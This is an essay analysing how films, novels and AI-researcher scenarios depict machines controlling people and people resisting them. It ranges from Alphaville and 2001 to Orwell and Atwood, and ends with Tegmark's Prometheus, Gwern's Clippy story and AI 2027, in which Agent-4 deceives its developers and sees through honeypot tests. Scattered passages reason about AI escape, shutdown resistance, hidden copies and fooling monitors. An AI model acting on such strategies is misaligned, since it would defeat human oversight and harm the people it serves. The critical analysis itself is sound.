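Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965) takes place in a city run by Alpha 60, a computer that talks to the inhabitants in a croaking voice and has outlawed love, poetry and anything else it cannot calculate. Words keep disappearing from the dictionary, much as they do in Orwell's Oceania. The authorities execute people for showing emotion, including a man who wept when his wife died. Lemmy Caution, a secret agent from the Outer Countries, arrives posing as a journalist. He has orders to destroy Alpha 60 and to capture or kill its inventor, Professor von Braun.

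Alpha 60 interrogates Caution, who sets it a riddle. He warns that if it ever finds the answer, it will destroy itself, because it will have become like him. He then shoots von Braun. Alpha 60 breaks down, and the people of the city stagger along the corridors and cling to the walls. Caution drives away with von Braun's daughter, Natacha, who slowly works out how to say she loves him.

Alpha 60's difficulty with the riddle makes sense, because the computer has spent years getting rid of everything that might have helped it understand the answer. It is harder to see why the riddle should destroy it. A computer can get stuck on a problem it cannot solve, but a programmer can prevent this by making it give up after a set time. Alpha 60 has a whole city to run, so it could have left the riddle unanswered. It also fails soon after von Braun is shot, and a viewer may suspect that his death contributed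 as much to the failure as the riddle did.

The same device works better in *The Fall of Colossus*, where the fatal problem comes from Martians who understand computers better than people do. Caution has no special knowledge of Alpha 60. He wins because Godard thinks that poetry and love are stronger than calculation, and the film defends that belief. It offers very little guidance on how an actual computer might fail.

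### A second machine

In the American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), the humans have a machine's help from the start. Harold Finch has built a surveillance system, the Machine, that uses cameras, phones and records to find terrorists for the US government. He has deliberately restricted the information it gives people, so he receives only the identity number of someone about to be involved in a violent crime. He and his partner, John Reese, have to find out whether that person is the victim or the culprit.

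A private company, Decima Technologies, then obtains a second system, Samaritan, and persuades the government to let it use the same sources. Samaritan has no such restrictions and starts having people killed. At the end of the third season, Finch's group cannot stop Samaritan from starting up, but they get into its servers beforehand and make it overlook seven people, including Finch and Reese.

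This blind spot is narrow. Samaritan's cameras can still see the seven, but it identifies them as the harmless people in their false papers, so they have to live as those people would. Finch becomes a university teacher, and Sameen Shaw, who used to kill people for the government, sells cosmetics in a department store. Samaritan may investigate them if they behave oddly, so although they are among the few people who have escaped it, they watch their own conduct all day, like the inmates in Foucault's account of the panopticon.

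The group could plausibly create the blind spot, because Samaritan was not yet running when they did it. It is less plausible that the blind spot lasts so long, since Samaritan knows it has enemies it cannot find and could compare its own records with what its human agents report. The writers partly allow for this by having Samaritan hunt for the group and eventually identify Shaw.

In the last season, Finch and an ally set copies of the Machine and Samaritan against each other on an isolated computer, and the Machine's copy keeps losing. Finch finally releases a virus that will destroy both systems and also damages computers far beyond its targets. Samaritan sends a copy of itself to a satellite. Reese dies defending a rooftop long enough to send a copy of the Machine after it, and this time the Machine wins. The series has led viewers to expect the opposite result and does little to explain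 why the last fight goes differently.

The victory also leaves a surveillance system in place, because the Machine survives and goes back to work without anyone asking the public whether it should. Viewers can accept this because they have spent five seasons learning to trust the Machine, but the people it watches know nothing about it.

*The Matrix* (1999) and its first two sequels end with a bargain between humans and machines. The machines keep most people in a simulated world and use their bodies for power. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the program that designed the simulation tells the hero, Neo, that his rebellion is part of the system of control and that the machines have already destroyed the free human city five times. He is in much the same position as Winston Smith in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who thought he had joined the Brotherhood. In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), Neo gains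 leverage because a program called Smith has copied itself over everyone in the simulation and the machines cannot stop it. Neo offers to fight Smith in return for peace. The machines accept and end their attack on the city. They keep running the simulation, but people who want to leave it may do so.

Both stories depend on a conflict between two powerful artificial minds with different aims, which gives people some influence that they would not have alone. But people have little say in how the fight goes, and their position afterwards depends on which mind wins. For example, Neo's promise would have been worthless if Smith had won.

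### Staying off the network

The two latest *Mission: Impossible* films have a more modern watcher. In *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a program called the Entity can enter any networked computer and forge what people see and hear through it. American intelligence officials have rows of typists copying digital files onto paper before the Entity can alter them. In Venice, it imitates a colleague's voice to send the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way through the streets. It also works through a human agent, Gabriel.

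The Entity sees through networks, so it cannot see paper or unconnected equipment. But this defence has limits in the films. In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity has human followers, some in government posts, who can go into rooms it cannot see. Working offline is also slow, and Hunt has only days because the Entity is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one after another.

Hunt's plan needs the Entity's original source code, which lies in a sunken Russian submarine, and hostile software written by his friend Luther Stickell. Together they will drive the Entity into a storage device in a South African data vault, where it was planning to survive the nuclear war. Hunt dives to the wreck for the code and later gets the software back from Gabriel during a fight between two old biplanes. In the vault, Grace, a professional pickpocket, has a fraction of a second to pull out the device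 after the Entity enters it, and she does so in time to trap it.

A program that has spread through the world's networks should not normally have one part whose loss destroys the whole. The writers justify the vault as a weakness by giving the Entity a reason to hide there. Its war will destroy the networks it lives on, so it needs somewhere safe to wait. But the Entity is supposed to be brilliant at prediction, and it could have prepared several shelters or left copies behind. If people had a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying any one copy, and each search were independent, they would destroy all of a hundred copies only about six times in a thousand (0.95 to the power of 100).

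The way people defeat the machine in the *Terminator* films changed as computers changed. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots. By 2029 the human resistance has broken its defences, and Skynet sends a robot back in time to kill Sarah Connor, whose son John will lead the resistance. Sarah crushes the robot in a hydraulic press. The victory over Skynet happens before the film's story begins, and a soldier from the future describes it only briefly. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Miles Dyson, an engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, helps the Connors destroy his research after they convince him of what it will cause. Dyson is the most useful kind of insider because Skynet does not yet exist to watch him.

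*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) has no such victory. John Connor sets out to destroy Skynet's central computer but discovers that there isn't one, because Skynet is software spread across ordinary computers. He is in an old fallout shelter when the missiles launch. A reader of *Vulcan's Hammer* in 1960 could easily imagine a powerful computer as a large machine in a particular basement, and by 2003 filmmakers could use that expectation to mislead both the hero and the audience.

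### What each way of winning requires

These plots often combine several weaknesses in the machine. The table lists the main ones and what must be true of the machine for people to exploit each.

| Means of victory | Where it appears | What the machine has to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | *Person of Interest*, the *Mission: Impossible* films | Sight of some people or places, and a way to find the gap in time |
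| Rival machine | *Vulcan's Hammer*, *Person of Interest*, *The Matrix Revolutions* | A decisive lead over every other machine |
| Insider | *Vulcan's Hammer*, *Terminator 2* | Independence from the people who build it or work for it |
| Physical access | *Vulcan's Hammer*, *The Final Reckoning* | Surviving copies elsewhere, or adequate guards |
| Contradiction | *Alphaville*, *The Fall of Colossus* | The ability to leave a problem unsolved |

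Plots in which insiders turn against the machine need the least contrivance. A machine that relies on officials, engineers or soldiers can lose their loyalty, however intelligent it is, and may even make this more likely by treating them badly, as Vulcan 3 does. But insiders usually have to use their access to exploit a second weakness. Dill withholds data and creates a temporary blind spot, while Barris brings his knowledge of Unity to the raid.

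How much physical access helps depends on the period and on how the machine works. It is useful against a computer in one building, but much less so against copied software. A blind spot tends to close as the machine learns about it, so people have to use it quickly. Vulcan 3 stopped relying on Dill for information as soon as it could build hammers. If it had also built a second computer somewhere else, Barris's bomb would have achieved much less.

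### False comfort or real dependence

These endings are open to the complaint that they offer false comfort. An author who has described an almost perfect watcher can make it careless in the last chapter, and the audience leaves believing that somebody brave will always find a way to switch it off. The Scottish writer Ewan Morrison makes a similar complaint about politics. In an interview with Gieben, in *The Juggernaut Can Be Stopped*, he accuses the cultural theorist Mark Fisher of attaching an "unearned happy ending" to a tragedy. Fisher hoped that something better could be built with new technology after runaway capitalism crashed, and Morrison thinks this amounts to waiting for a rescue.

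Morrison's own novel, *For Emma* (2025), is about a young woman who dies in an experiment with a brain implant and microscopic medical robots. Companies carry out widespread surveillance in its world, but there is no ruling machine to defeat. Gieben presents the interview as a scene from a similar near future. The two men search a hotel room for listening devices, unplug the appliances and seal their phones' SIM cards in a foil bag. Gieben sends out the text just before armed men break down the door, which is a small victory even though neither speaker escapes.

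Morrison still rejects the idea that the future is fixed, saying that the advance of "techno-capital" can "actually be stopped, or has to be". But the need to stop something is no evidence that people can, and a story with a happy ending can easily hide the difference. In *Vulcan's Hammer*, the world needs to be rid of the computer, so the hammers fail to stop a hundred men.

Dick had defended hopeful endings five years before the novel came out, in a 1955 essay called "Pessimism in Science Fiction", which Jones (2021) discusses in *Partial solutions to the menace*. Dick argued that it was not enough for science fiction to be apocalyptic, even with two superpowers threatening to end human life. To work as social criticism, a story also had to offer a "partial solution to the menace". On this view, a story that shows only catastrophe warns readers of the danger but doesn't help them think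 about how the world could be otherwise. The solution didn't have to settle everything, and people who have destroyed Vulcan 3 can still build Vulcan 4.

His argument explains why a writer might want a solution, but not whether the solution would work. A better defence is that some of these endings depend on things a real machine would need, such as power, hardware and human help. Writers of bleak endings can hide these needs as easily as writers of happy endings can exaggerate them. The film of *Colossus*, for example, hides the need for outside power by giving the machine its own reactor.

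But people can use a machine's dependence on them only if they can withdraw their help together, act before it can replace them, and live without it. If they don't withdraw together, the machine can punish the first few who try. The people of Alphaville can hardly stand up once Alpha 60 fails, and Finch's virus harms many who had never heard of Samaritan. A government that relied on Vulcan 3 for every major decision would also have struggled at first without it, but Dick ends his novel before that point.

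By these standards, the complaint is fair to *Alphaville* and to the last fight in *Person of Interest*, where the machine loses mainly because the plot requires it. It is less fair to Dill's withheld data or Dyson's change of mind, because both men hold jobs that the machine, or the project that will produce it, still depends on. Neither lives to see the result. Dill dies in Geneva, and Dyson, badly wounded, blows up his laboratory with himself inside.

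## How a story makes resistance look impossible

Colossus defeats a conspiracy backed by two governments, while a hundred men are enough to destroy Vulcan 3. The machines differ, and so does the way Jones and Dick tell their stories. Nine narrative devices recur in stories where resistance looks hopeless. Each is a choice of plot, viewpoint, timing or ending that steers what the audience believes is possible.

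Six of the nine devices describe powers of the ruler. It sees everything, predicts everything, thinks faster than its opponents, controls hostages or systems that people need to live, keeps its opponents apart, or secretly runs the resistance. Examining a real machine could show whether it had any of these powers. The other three devices are a narrative that begins after the defeat, a lone hero who stands in for all of society, and an ending that rules out every escape. These affect only what the audience knows, and they would make a weak ruler look as secure as a strong one.

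The devices alter a plot that theorists of dystopia have described in some detail. In Tom Moylan's account, which He summarises, the story opens inside a nightmarish society. A seemingly contented citizen becomes alienated, understands what is wrong and acts, leading to a climax that may or may not change anything. Baccolini (2022), in *Recovering Hope in Darkness*, calls this a counter-narrative because it develops against the rulers' official version of events. A writer can stop the counter-narrative at any stage. A watcher can catch the citizen at the first sign of discontent, isolation can keep one person's discontent from becoming a movement, and a bleak ending can undo whatever the movement achieves.

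### Perfect perception

Late in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston realizes in his cell that the Thought Police have been watching him for seven years. He had left a speck of whitish dust on the cover of his diary so he would know if anyone moved the book. They moved it and put the speck back. Readers who shared Winston's relief at each private moment now have to imagine that he was being watched in all of them, and they will distrust any other hiding place the author offers.

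Orwell shows how much a state can learn about one clerk it already suspects. Picking plotters out of a whole population is harder, because even a very accurate test makes many mistakes when it is used on everyone. Readers can easily miss this difference and assume that the state could learn as much about everyone and would know whom to arrest.

Suppose a machine tests all 8 billion people on Earth, of whom 10,000 are plotting against it. Call the share of plotters p. The detection rate, s, is the share of plotters whom the test flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged person really is a plotter is then:

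P(plotter | flagged) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the number of plotters on the list, and the bottom is the number of people on it. If the test catches 99.9 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent people, it finds 9,990 of the 10,000 plotters. But it also flags about 8 million innocent people, so someone on the list has only about a 0.12 per cent chance of being a plotter. The machine can do better by giving everyone on the list a second test, then a third, and keeping only the people every test flags.

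| Tests so far | Plotters on the list | Innocent people on the list | Chance that a listed person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,990 | about 8 million | about 0.12% |
| 2 | 9,980 | about 8,000 | about 56% |
| 3 | 9,970 | about 8 | about 99.9% |

These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, so that an innocent person flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the second. In practice, the same fact may cause both tests to err. If a thriller writer reads about explosives and messages friends about killing a president, a test of her reading and a test of her messages will both flag her. If one in ten of the people wrongly flagged by the first test were in her position, about 800,000 innocent people would stay on the list however many tests followed, and the chance that a listed person was a plotter would never rise much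 above 1.2 per cent.

More sources of data do not necessarily solve this problem. *The Spatialities of Surveillance Capitalism* (Bevington, 2021) discusses the "surveillant assemblage", Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson's term for the way separate public and private monitoring systems combine their data about a person. If a bank, a shop and a police force each independently notice something odd about someone, their agreement is strong evidence, but if two of them copied the suspicion from the third, their agreement adds nothing to the original report.

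The machine also has to check people cheaply. If a detective needed ten hours for each name on the first list and worked 1,600 hours a year, the job would occupy about 50,000 detectives for a year. A machine that could run 10,000 copies of itself, each taking a minute to check a person's records, would finish the list in about thirteen hours. In George Lucas's film *THX 1138* (1971), by contrast, robot police chase a man almost to the surface of an underground city and then turn back because the pursuit has gone over budget.

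A superintelligent watcher could therefore check its suspicions much more easily than a police force could. Making its errors independent would be harder, because 10,000 copies of one mind will tend to make the same mistake about the same thriller writer. But it could look for a different kind of evidence, perhaps by finding her contract with a publisher or starting a conversation with her. It could do this for millions of people, whereas a police force would have to choose a few. With enough independent evidence, such a machine could come close to perceiving as much as the all-seeing AIs in fiction.

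It would still miss about thirty of the 10,000 plotters over the three tests, and people who know what the tests look for can change their behaviour to raise that number. A ruler might instead punish everyone on the first list and accept the mistakes. But if the ruler ran that test every day and its errors were independent each time, about 31 per cent of innocent people would appear on the list at least once in a year. Obedience would no longer keep anybody safe, so people would have less to lose by resisting.

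Film strengthens the impression that the watcher sees everything, because the audience often looks through the watcher's cameras. Zimmer (2015) argues in *Surveillance Cinema* that these films tell their stories through a combination of surveillance technology and film technique. Continuity editing, for example, joins separate shots so that they look like one unbroken action. When a director cuts smoothly from a street camera to a satellite picture of the same fugitive, the audience can forget that someone had to find him again in the second picture.

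Zimmer also points out that even a simple investigation plot needs evasions, ambiguities and false leads, so stories about surveillance often undermine the certainty they seem to promise. In *Enemy of the State* (1998), government agents track a lawyer by satellite, but he has to keep escaping them for the plot to continue.

### Perfect prediction

In the third season of the American television series *Westworld* (2020), a computer called Rehoboam forecasts the course of each person's life. Dolores, a robot who is fighting it, takes a construction worker named Caleb to a pier and tells him that Rehoboam predicts he will kill himself there in ten to twelve years. A forecast like this makes resistance look futile as well as dangerous, because if the computer can already predict what Caleb will do, its calculations seem to include any rebellion of his.

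The device depends on the future being a fact the machine can read, but Rehoboam partly causes what it predicts. Dolores explains that its forecast keeps Caleb out of good jobs and discourages anyone from investing in him, which makes his suicide more likely. Walton's *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* draws on a similar point by the scholar Kate Crawford about real systems. When a computer sorts people into categories, its decisions change their lives, which in turn changes how well the categories fit.

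People can also make a forecast wrong once they know about it. If the machine has to announce whether Caleb will turn left or right, and he has decided to do the opposite, no announcement can be correct. A ruler that depends on prediction therefore has a reason to keep its predictions secret. Later in the season, Dolores sends everyone in the world their own file, and riots break out.

Better data may extend a forecast less than the audience expects. If small errors in a system double every day, measuring its present state a thousand times more accurately extends useful prediction by only about ten days. Human affairs do not follow such an exact rule, but a machine predicting what a city will do next year faces a similar problem.

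However, a ruler does not need long-range prediction if it can correct its course quickly enough. The Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" are more plausible than Rehoboam because they do not have to predict who will disobey; they can account for the disobedience in their next calculation.

Films about complete foresight often run into paradoxes. Zimmer's example is *Déjà Vu* (2006), in which a federal agent goes back in time and prevents an attack in New Orleans that has already happened. But without the attack, he would have had no reason to go back. Zimmer connects such plots with the American security policy of acting against threats in advance, and argues that they show the promise of total prevention to be a fantasy.

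### Speed

Jason Dill struggles to keep up with Vulcan 3 even when it is answering his own questions. In a scene that He discusses, its replies run past as a ribbon of letters that vanish almost as soon as they form, and Dill breaks into a sweat. The reader, in the same position, may feel that the machine has settled the matter before anyone has understood the question. He connects this with a wider cultural obsession with speed and efficiency.

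A machine that thinks a million times faster can't necessarily act a million times faster. If a weapon takes twenty days to design and eighty to manufacture, a machine that could design it instantly would still need eighty days to make it. The machine might find a better way to manufacture the weapon, but it would still have to wait for materials to arrive and factories to run. In *The Terminator*, the soldier from the future says that Skynet "decided our fate in a microsecond", but decades later the war is still going on and Skynet is losing.

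Speed matters most when the machine already controls the equipment it needs. It can then forge a message, copy itself or order a missile launch with hardly any physical work. Building a fleet of robots would take months, but writers can hide this by leaving out the construction. The robots appear between one scene and the next, and the audience credits the machine's intelligence.

People can make up for some of their slowness by planning ahead. If workers have already agreed to shut down a power station when a certain signal arrives, they do not have to outthink the machine at that moment. But they have to agree on the signal without the machine finding out, so planning ahead works only if the machine's perception is imperfect.

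### Hostages and vital systems

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. HAL reads the lips of two astronauts discussing whether to disconnect it, then kills one of them, Frank Poole. While the other, David Bowman, is outside in a small pod recovering the body, HAL switches off the life support of three hibernating crew members. Bowman then asks HAL to open the ship's doors, and it calmly refuses.

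When a man argues with the system that controls his air supply, any act of defiance can look irresponsible because it endangers him or other people. The blame shifts from the machine that makes the threat to the person who provokes it. Jones uses the same pressure on a larger scale in *Colossus*, where the machine holds whole cities hostage.

Such control is complete only if every route to what people need passes through the machine. HAL's control is incomplete because it cannot stop Bowman from using the emergency airlock. Bowman has no helmet, but he fires himself from the pod into the airlock, closes the outer door by hand, and then removes HAL's memory units one by one. In another story, a manual valve, a local generator or a store of food could serve the same purpose.

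HAL also makes a mistake about threats. People obey a hostage-taker because they expect obedience to save someone, but HAL has already killed the other hostages and told Bowman that he cannot come back inside. Bowman therefore has almost nothing to lose by risking his life in the airlock. Colossus uses threats better, because it kills some people but leaves many others alive to threaten.

The machine may need outside supplies to keep running, though fiction often leaves this out. Walton notes that real AI depends on rare minerals and large amounts of energy, and criticises science fiction for paying little attention to either. Walton is concerned with environmental damage, but people might also resist a machine by cutting off its mines or power lines. Resistance becomes much harder if the machine can supply itself and does not need the people it threatens.

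### Opponents who cannot find or trust one another

Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) describes an island with no private places, so there is nowhere to meet in secret. Peter Marks, an English professor whom Wyndham (2020) interviewed for *Bigger Brother is watching*, explains that the people of this perfect society are supposed to be so good that they don't need secret meetings. Discussing affairs of state outside the official assemblies is also a capital crime. In *Imagining Surveillance*, Marks treats the lack of meeting places as one of many forms of surveillance in utopian fiction, which people sometimes accept and sometimes reject, with varying success.

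Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* (1985) shows what life feels like without such places. Gilead, a religious dictatorship, forces fertile women to bear children for its officials, and its secret police, the Eyes, watch for dissent. Offred, the narrator, goes shopping with another of these women, Ofglen. They exchange pious phrases, and each takes the other for a believer. One day they stop at the window of a shop where machines print prayers. Their eyes meet in the glass, and Ofglen asks whether Offred thinks God listens to the machines. Offred knows the question is treason, but she answers that she doesn't.

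Atwood confines the reader to what Offred knows, so until that moment Ofglen's obedience looks real to both of them. This limited view makes resistance look impossible. When everyone on the street seems loyal, it is natural to conclude that they are, although some of them may be drawing the same conclusion about Offred. Ofglen takes the same risk in trusting Offred that Winston took in trusting O'Brien, but she happens to be right.

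The danger of being reported grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose half of all people would join a plot and the other half would report it. Someone who approached five people at random would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding five allies. If she chose so well that nineteen out of twenty would join, the chance would rise to 77 per cent. Friends, relatives and colleagues who trusted one another before the takeover therefore have a great advantage over strangers. So do people who can see many others protesting, because they do not have to guess what the others think.

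A superintelligent ruler might remove much of this advantage. If most conversations passed through its networks, it could imitate a friend's voice or warn two people against each other, and do this to millions of people at once. Meeting in person would help, but only where the machine had no camera, microphone or human informer. This plot device describes one of the more realistic dangers, particularly in a society that has stopped doing things face to face.

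Resistance also takes more than finding allies. Walton discusses Annalee Newitz's story "The Blue Fairy's Manifesto" (2020), in which an organiser visits automated workplaces to unlock robots and recruit them to a rebellion. She can reach the robots but mostly fails to organise them.

### A resistance that the ruler runs

David Mitchell's novel *Cloud Atlas* (2004) includes the story of Sonmi-451, a cloned restaurant worker in a future Korea. Rebels from a movement called Union help her escape, and she writes declarations against the system that enslaves clones. Before her execution, she tells an official that the state staged nearly all of this. Union attracts discontented people so the authorities can watch them, and it gives the public an enemy to fear.

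This kind of revelation shows the reader that the apparent means of escape served the ruler, as O'Brien's false welcome to Winston did. The reader sees their earlier hopes differently and has good reason to suspect any rebels who appear later.

A ruler who creates a false resistance movement has to give it some real substance, or it will attract nobody. In David Mitchell's *Cloud Atlas*, the state assumes it can let people read Sonmi's arguments without anyone believing them. She has seen through the plot for some time, but goes along with it because her trial will publicise her declarations throughout the country. In a later part of the novel, set long after the state that killed her has fallen, people worship her as a goddess, though they misunderstand who she was.

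Sometimes the audience has only the ruler's word that the resistance was a deception. O'Brien claims to have helped write the forbidden book attributed to Goldstein, and the program in *The Matrix Reloaded* tells Neo that his rebellion is part of the plan. They may be telling the truth, but both gain if their listener gives up, so a real prisoner would be wise to want other evidence.

A machine could run such a movement online with few resources, using a program to play nine members of a group of ten in which only the tenth is a real dissident. The dissident could test the group by asking to meet the others in one room. That would expose the program unless the machine also had human agents, and some of those agents might change sides after hearing the arguments.

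### Starting after the defeat

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) opens in a small hexagonal room deep underground, where a woman named Vashti lives alone and presses buttons for food, music and conversation. Roger Clarke points out in his notes on dystopian novels that the machines have already taken over. Vashti remembers no other way of life, and she finds her son Kuno's wish to visit the surface disturbing.

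Baccolini contrasts this kind of opening with the traditional utopia, in which a visitor travels to the good society and compares it with home. A dystopian story usually has no such visitor. The reader learns the rules of the bad society from a protagonist who already lives in it and at first takes it for granted. Moylan observes that the ordinary setting delays the reader's sense of strangeness.

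A story that begins after the machine has taken over leaves out the period when resistance would have been easiest. People had to build Vashti's machine, supply it, and decide to live underground, and some of them could presumably have refused. When a story skips this period, the reader has to assume that the takeover was possible and that every attempt to stop it failed, and the writer doesn't have to show either.

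Writers do fill in some of this missing time. Adam Stock calls the period between the author's day and the main events of the story "future-history", and readers usually learn about it in fragments. The fragments in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are especially unreliable because the Party keeps rewriting them. Winston asks an old man in a pub whether life was better before the revolution, but gets only scattered memories. Baccolini regards recovering history and memory as an important form of resistance in dystopias, and for Winston it would mean learning that people had once lived differently.

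Forster shows that the machine's control has limits by letting Kuno find a ventilation shaft left over from the building of the underground city. Kuno climbs it to the surface and discovers people living there, although the inhabitants below believe nobody could. The machine's control had seemed universal to Vashti only because she knew nothing beyond it.

Even without a takeover, resistance can look impossible. Dencik (2018), in *Surveillance realism and the politics of imagination*, uses "surveillance realism" to describe a condition in which surveillance has become so normal that people have trouble imagining an alternative. Her research concerns Britain after Edward Snowden leaked details of government surveillance. A story that starts after the defeat may reinforce that difficulty, or it may make readers notice that the author left out the period they are living in.

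### One hero for everyone

Mae Holland, the main character of Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle* (2013), works for a technology company that is close to making everyone's life public. She wears a camera that broadcasts to millions of viewers. Ty, one of the company's founders, has come to fear what he created and asks her to read those viewers a warning. She reports him to the other founders instead, and the company carries on.

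The future seems to depend on Mae, so when she refuses, resistance appears to be over. According to He, Baccolini observed in 1992 that dystopian narratives often focus on "a character who questions". This works well in a story because readers can follow one person's doubts more easily than those of a million people. But it also encourages them to assume that nobody else is trying to resist, or that everyone else would fail for the same reasons.

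The same arithmetic that doomed the conspirators in *Colossus* can favour the resistance. If a thousand groups each had an independent one in a hundred chance of success, the chance of them all failing would be about one in 23,000. But the chances may not be independent, because a machine that learned from the first attempt could make all the others harder. This is a better reason for pessimism than one hero's failure.

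In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the proles, the working people outside the Party, make up about 85 per cent of Oceania's population, and most of them have no telescreen at home. Winston writes that any hope must lie with them, but the novel follows Winston to his imprisonment instead. His lover Julia refuses to accept "as a law of nature that the individual is always defeated". Even if she is wrong about individuals, that would not mean 85 per cent of the population must lose.

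Many recent novels have moved away from the lone hero. In *Speculative Fiction, Sociology, and Surveillance Studies*, Hinchliffe finds that this century's dystopian fiction often shows people bringing about change through collective action. Hinchliffe also argues that surveillance scholars have neglected this fiction, especially novels from outside the global north. Baccolini and Moylan likewise describe "critical dystopias", a form that became prominent in the 1980s, in which small groups struggle for change and pockets of a better society survive inside the bad one.

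In *Absent Rebels* (2021), Annika Gonnermann argues that novels such as *The Circle* and *Cloud Atlas* lack rebels because power in the systems they portray lies in networks of companies and markets, so there is no Big Brother to overthrow. She thinks this absence encourages readers to look for alternatives themselves. In *Review of Absent Rebels*, Eldridge (2023) finds her ambitious and sometimes perceptive, but objects that she rarely supports her claims about readers with evidence. Gonnermann's description is also too broad for these two novels, since Ty opposes the Circle and Sonmi defies her state even though it has staged her escape.

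### An ending that closes every exit

Winston's story in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* ends with "He loved Big Brother", followed in most editions by "THE END". The Welsh critic Raymond Williams thought that a story built this way left no hope. *Framing Catastrophe*, an article on dystopian endings, describes a problem that Williams and the American critic Fredric Jameson both saw in such stories. If a dystopia is a warning, making its world more inescapable weakens it as a call to resist.

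Marks takes the opposite view. He told Wyndham that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is "an activating book rather than a pacifying book", because readers finish it determined to prevent such a society. Baccolini's account allows for both responses. The characters in classical dystopias cannot escape, so any hope has to come from readers who take the story as a warning. Critical dystopias keep some hope inside the story by leaving the ending open. Experiments could test which kind of ending moves people to act.

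A closed ending is weak as a prediction because the author chooses where the story stops, and the audience has to take whatever is true there as permanent. Readers who stopped at the end of Jones's *Colossus* would have thought that the computer could not be beaten, but it falls in the sequel.

In Orwell's novel, an appendix on Newspeak, the Party's artificial language, follows "THE END". It is in ordinary English and the past tense, and some readers, including Atwood, have taken this to mean that the Party eventually fell. The appendix does not describe the fall and may be only a convenient way to explain the language, but it offers more hope than Winston's last thought.

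Atwood leaves less doubt in *The Handmaid's Tale* that the regime falls. Offred's account ends as she steps into a van without knowing whether the men who have come for her are police or rescuers. The epilogue is set at an academic conference in 2195, where historians discuss Gilead as a vanished regime. They have found Offred's recordings but cannot establish what happened to her. Atwood does not show how people brought Gilead down, so her ending is no better evidence than Orwell's about what would defeat such a state.

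## Takeover stories written by AI researchers

Some people who work on AI have written stories to convince readers that a takeover could really happen. They try to fill in the steps between the present and humanity's defeat, which lets readers judge how likely each step is. Atwood, by contrast, could leave out how Gilead fell, because readers don't expect a novel to explain how to bring down a dictatorship.

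The two most detailed scenarios came out in 2025. AI 2027 is about an American company whose AI deceives it, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a long story about an AI called Sable. Other writers had tried out many of the same ideas over the previous decade.

### Earlier scenarios

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which the Omega Team, a secret group inside a company, builds an AI called Prometheus. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet and let it learn from a stored copy of much of the web. It first earns money from small online jobs and then makes films, which the team releases through front companies. Later the Omegas set up news channels, win the audience's trust with good reporting, and gradually use that trust to change politics. By the end, an alliance they control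 governs the world. Nobody has resisted, because outsiders have seen only good films and reliable news.

Prometheus stays obedient in this tale, so a few humans win. Tegmark then considers how it might break out and lists twelve futures that could follow. In one, an AI dictator enforces strict rules and most people approve. In another, the AI looks after everyone but hides so well that many people doubt it exists. In the "conquerors" future, AI gets rid of humanity by a method people don't understand. Under the heading "1984", a human government uses Orwellian surveillance to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

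The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored a similar use of surveillance in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, anybody can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, the police would have to stop all of the roughly 8,000 people who did.

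Bostrom described a "high-tech panopticon" as a possible safeguard. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and an AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. Bentham's inspector could not watch every prisoner at once and relied on them not knowing when they were being watched, but this system would monitor everyone all the time. Bostrom recognised that it could help a tyrant and did not welcome it, but he thought the world might need it. It would also be very useful to a hostile AI, which could take over the software that selects what the officers see.

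Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, published the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022. Branwen wanted to help readers imagine a sudden takeover that used only known kinds of neural network, and the story's first heading is "1 Second". An AI that has read a lot of internet culture begins to suspect that it is Clippy, the talking paperclip from old Microsoft software, and works out how much it could gain if it were. It escapes, stirs up trouble on social media to distract people while it takes over more computers, and finally kills everyone.

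According to *Clippy²*, a forum post about Branwen's story, humans in the story have already had a warning from an earlier AI accident. It led to international rules against a repeat, but competition keeps the research going. An annotated version of the story links its events to real research. Such references can show that elements of the plot exist, but not that they would combine as they do in the story.

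### *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The team had run about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and more than 100 people had commented on the scenario.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each AI it builds to speed up work on the next. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of these AIs, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, starts using it. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed, so for Agent-4 roughly a year passes every week. OpenBrain wanted Agent-4 to be honest, but the training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of questions the company could not tell honest answers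 from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and it cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects.

At this stage humans are still monitoring the AIs. Older AIs check Agent-4's work, and the safety team uses probes to look for signs of deception in its internal activity. The team also sets traps. In one, a fake AI rights activist pretends to have broken in and offers to move Agent-3, the previous model, to an unmonitored computer. O'Brien tricks Winston in a similar way in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* by posing as a member of the resistance, but these AIs are clever enough to guess that the offer may be a test.

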